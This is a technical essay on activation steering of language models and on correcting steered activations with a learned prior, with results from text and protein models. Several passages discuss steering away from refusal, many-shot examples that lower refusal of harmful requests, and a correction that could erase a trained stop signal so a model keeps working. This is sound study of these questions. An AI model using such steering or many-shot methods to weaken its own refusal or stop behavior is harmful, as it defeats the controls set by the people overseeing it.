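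Experiments with handwritten digits show the drawback of restricting reconstructions to the generator's range. The generator had 20 inputs and 784 output pixels. The method did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso, a standard method without a learned prior, did with 400. But it stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it after more than 500. When the true image came from the generator itself, the method recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements, so most of the remaining error on real digits came from the generator's limited range.

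GLP has no such bottleneck, since its noise has as many dimensions as the activation. Manifold steering is closer to a limited-range generator, because its edit can only move along a fitted curve within 64 dimensions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* found that distances along the curves correlated with distances between the model's outputs, at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for weekdays, letters and ages. So in those tasks, restricting the activation also restricted the answer. But each answer was a single word, and new behavior can take other forms.

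### Three kinds of novelty

An edit can create an activation unlike any in the base model, combine familiar features in a new way, or lead to behavior over many tokens that the base model would not show. GLP models the activation of one token at one layer, so it restricts these three outcomes to very different degrees.

The correction restricts new activations most because it models activations. It removes most of any value along a direction that hardly varies in web text, even if no value is strictly impossible.

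New combinations of features can survive correction more easily. GLP models all 4,096 numbers together, so it can learn that two features rarely occur at once even if each is common. Suppose one feature is active on a million of the billion training tokens, and a second is active on only ten of those million. The prior odds are then about 100,000 to 1 against keeping the second feature. By the calculation in the two-mode example, the second feature would still usually survive exact posterior sampling at t = 0.5 if it moved the activation more than about 5.4 units, which is only 8% of the length of a typical standardized activation.

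A combination can also be spread over several tokens. Turner and colleagues' example of eloquent mathematics might need one token to represent the argument and another to represent the style. GLP corrects each token separately, so it cannot detect that the pair is unusual.

A model may be able to behave in a new way without any unusual activation. Suppose an answer offers 100 independent chances to admit uncertainty, and the base model takes each with probability one half. It would take at least 85 in only about two answers out of ten trillion, which is effectively never. If steering raises the rate to 90%, 96% of answers reach 85. Each choice is still one the base model makes half of the time, so a prior over single tokens should penalize the steered answers only slightly.

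Weakening the edit can still make such behavior rare. If correction reduced the rate from 90% to 70%, only about 0.04% of answers would reach 85. Correction does the least to rule out long sequences of behavior, but the effects of weakening the edit can accumulate over them.

The aligned model's later layers can also add novelty, because post-training has changed their weights too.

### States that no prompt produces

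Steering can produce activations that no prompt can, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). The function in the title maps each prompt to the activation the model computes for it, and it would be surjective if every point in activation space came from some prompt.

Prompts are discrete, so there are at most countably many (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The activations they produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space. If a randomly chosen vector is added to one of these points, the result has zero probability of being exactly another.

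Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover these vectors, Mishra and colleagues treat the distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. They assume the model's internal functions are real-analytic, a type of smooth function that many transformers use. The distance is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. The result holds for weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and they extend it to trained models using an earlier proof about gradient descent. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

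They also tested three small aligned models with steering vectors for refusal and an evil persona. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When forced to choose the nearest token each time, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which led to unsteered answers.

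The theorem concerns only exact equality, so it would also hold for an added vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no visible effect on the text. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. In the experiments the distances were far from tiny, but the search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

The theorem also doesn't cover rounding, and computers store activations with limited precision. An activation in Llama 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation at their last token. Probability zero is therefore too strong a claim for a real computer, though this doesn't show that any prompt matches a given steered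 activation. The algorithm still failed on steered activations in a model whose weights had only four-bit precision.

### Would full correction remove what steering adds?

Correction with GLP would not return a steered activation to exactly one that a prompt can produce. Prompts can produce only countably many activations, and a smooth distribution assigns zero probability to any countable set, so GLP's prior assigns zero probability to the set of prompt-reachable activations. By the theorem about posteriors, an exact correction under that prior would almost surely land outside the set too, even at t = 1, when nothing of the edit remains.

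A perfect prior, one that exactly matched the base model's real activations on web text, would return only activations from that countable set. It would exclude practically every activation of the aligned model, edited or not, because different weights almost surely produce slightly different numbers. Exact exclusion is therefore a poor test of lost behavior. A better test is whether the corrected activation is close enough to the aligned one for later layers to produce similar outputs from both.

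By that looser standard, correction probably removes some of what steering adds, since it moves rare values toward common ones. Mishra and colleagues did not test corrected activations, but researchers could use their algorithm to measure the distance from a steered activation to the nearest one that a prompt produces, then repeat the measurement after correction at several noise levels.

However, bringing the activation closer to natural ones does not necessarily remove the behavior. Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 example exchanges before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model refused much less often, as it did under steering. Yet its activations moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Two very different internal states can lead to similar answers, so a correction could remove one state while the model still reaches the answer through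 the other.

### Steering as a change of belief

The theorem about priors can also be applied to the language model itself. In work first released in November 2025, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that a model holds beliefs about which concept, such as a persona, it should express. It learns the possible concepts during pretraining. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior probability. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up:

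log posterior odds = log prior odds + steering + evidence from examples

Suppose the odds against a persona are 999 to 1, which is a log-odds of −6.9. Steering that adds 5 to the log-odds raises the persona's probability to 13%, and examples that add another 3 raise it to 75%. If correction kept 71% of the steering effect, the final probability would be 41%. A larger steering coefficient would make up the difference.

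On this account, correction at most weakens the change in belief. Pretraining sets a stricter limit. If a concept has zero prior probability, its log odds are minus infinity, and no finite amount of steering changes them. Steering would then not create new concepts even without correction, though it could make an unlikely one dominant.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on five personas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, varying both the steering strength and the number of examples. Their formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But each answer was only "Yes" or "No", and they chose behaviors that they expected the model to learn almost perfectly from at most 128 examples. Prompts can produce those behaviors, so the experiment can't show whether steering produces behaviors that prompts can't.

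Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent, because no sequence of examples reproduces the steered activations. The two papers are compatible if the belief account describes only the model's outputs, without specifying the activations behind them. Steering can produce an output that fits the formula even if no prompt can produce the same activations.

### What happened in protein models

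Proteins offer a better chance to measure novelty, because large databases record natural sequences and their properties can be calculated with standard formulas. Hinjos and Urcelay steered a protein model to raise or lower three properties. They compared the effects of steering up and down, which cancels any shift that correction alone causes. The table gives the difference between the two effects, in standard deviations of each property among natural proteins. Steering strength is the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation.

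| Property | Strength 0.13, uncorrected | Strength 0.13, corrected | Strength 0.64, uncorrected | Strength 0.64, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Correction made the steering more effective in every case, even though a GLP trained on ordinary proteins pulled each activation toward typical values. Some of the difference between the two groups only made up for their starting points, because the proteins steered upward began low and those steered downward began high. If this accounted for 3 of the 7.4 standard deviations for hydrophobicity, the groups would still end more than 4 apart, so the average of at least one would be more than 2 from the natural average. A prior over single activations does not keep the finished sequence typical.

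Hinjos and Urcelay checked this more directly by running the finished sequences back through the protein model and measuring how typical the new activations were. Correction had restored typical activations before the model selected amino acids, but the finished sequences were no more typical with correction than without it. The effect is lost because the model converts each corrected activation into an amino acid, then computes new activations from the whole sequence. A chat model also converts activations into tokens that it later takes as input, but it can keep using the corrected activations of earlier tokens through its cache.

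These results do not show that correction helps produce useful new proteins. Hinjos and Urcelay report no comparison between the generated sequences and their closest natural relatives. The sequences are almost certainly new in a trivial sense, since 30 rounds of rewriting a tenth of each protein change about 96% of its positions at least once. A separate model also predicted they would fold poorly. Its confidence score fell from 0.37–0.65 for the natural proteins to 0.23–0.32 after rewriting, even without steering or correction.

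More complex structures were harder to produce. Hinjos and Urcelay steered toward four of them by fixing the value of one SAE feature. Only the helix, which depends mostly on neighboring amino acids, improved consistently with correction. Correction usually reduced the share of beta strands, and no sequence contained a complete zinc finger, with or without correction. Both structures require distant parts of the protein to fit together. An edit that pushes every position in the same way can't arrange this, so the failures are stronger evidence about the edit than about the prior. The equivalent in text might be a long plan whose steps depend on one another.

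Without steering, correction raised the share of leucine, the most common amino acid in natural proteins, by about six percentage points, making the sequences less varied in that respect. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that a search for new proteins could use GLP to hold activations at the edge of the range it models as typical instead of pulling them toward the center.

### When the limit would matter for aligned behavior

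Exclusion would matter only if an aligned behavior depended on a particular state at one token, in the layer GLP corrects, and the prior gave that state practically no probability. The later layers would also have to be unable to produce the behavior from whatever state replaced it.

Ordinary refusal probably does not meet these conditions. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed to comply with about a third of harmful requests, so non-compliance is not new to it. Their preference-trained model refused more reliably. If requests were independent, the base model would fail to comply with ten in a row about 0.002% of the time, compared with 89% for the preference-trained model. Reliable refusal is therefore new mainly as a pattern over many answers, and correction could disrupt that pattern by making refusal less likely, even if refusal remains possible.

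Correction is more likely to remove behavior that depends on signals absent from web pages, especially if post-training created new features for that behavior. Suppose developers train a model to stop a task whenever it sees a special token that never appears on web pages. The stop signal might lie along a direction that hardly varies in GLP's training data. Correction could then replace the activation with one typical of ordinary text, and the model might continue the task. Leaving that token uncorrected would avoid the problem, as long as no other token had to carry the same signal.

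Testing the strong claim also requires a working definition of "never showed". If a behavior is absent from 10,000 answers by the base model, using the prompts most likely to produce it, its true rate under those prompts is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Researchers could then steer the aligned model toward the behavior with correction turned on. If it appeared in 5% of answers, the strong claim would be false for that behavior. If it appeared only without correction, they could raise the steering coefficient in steps with correction on. The behavior should eventually appear if correction only shrinks the edit, but not if correction excludes the behavior entirely.
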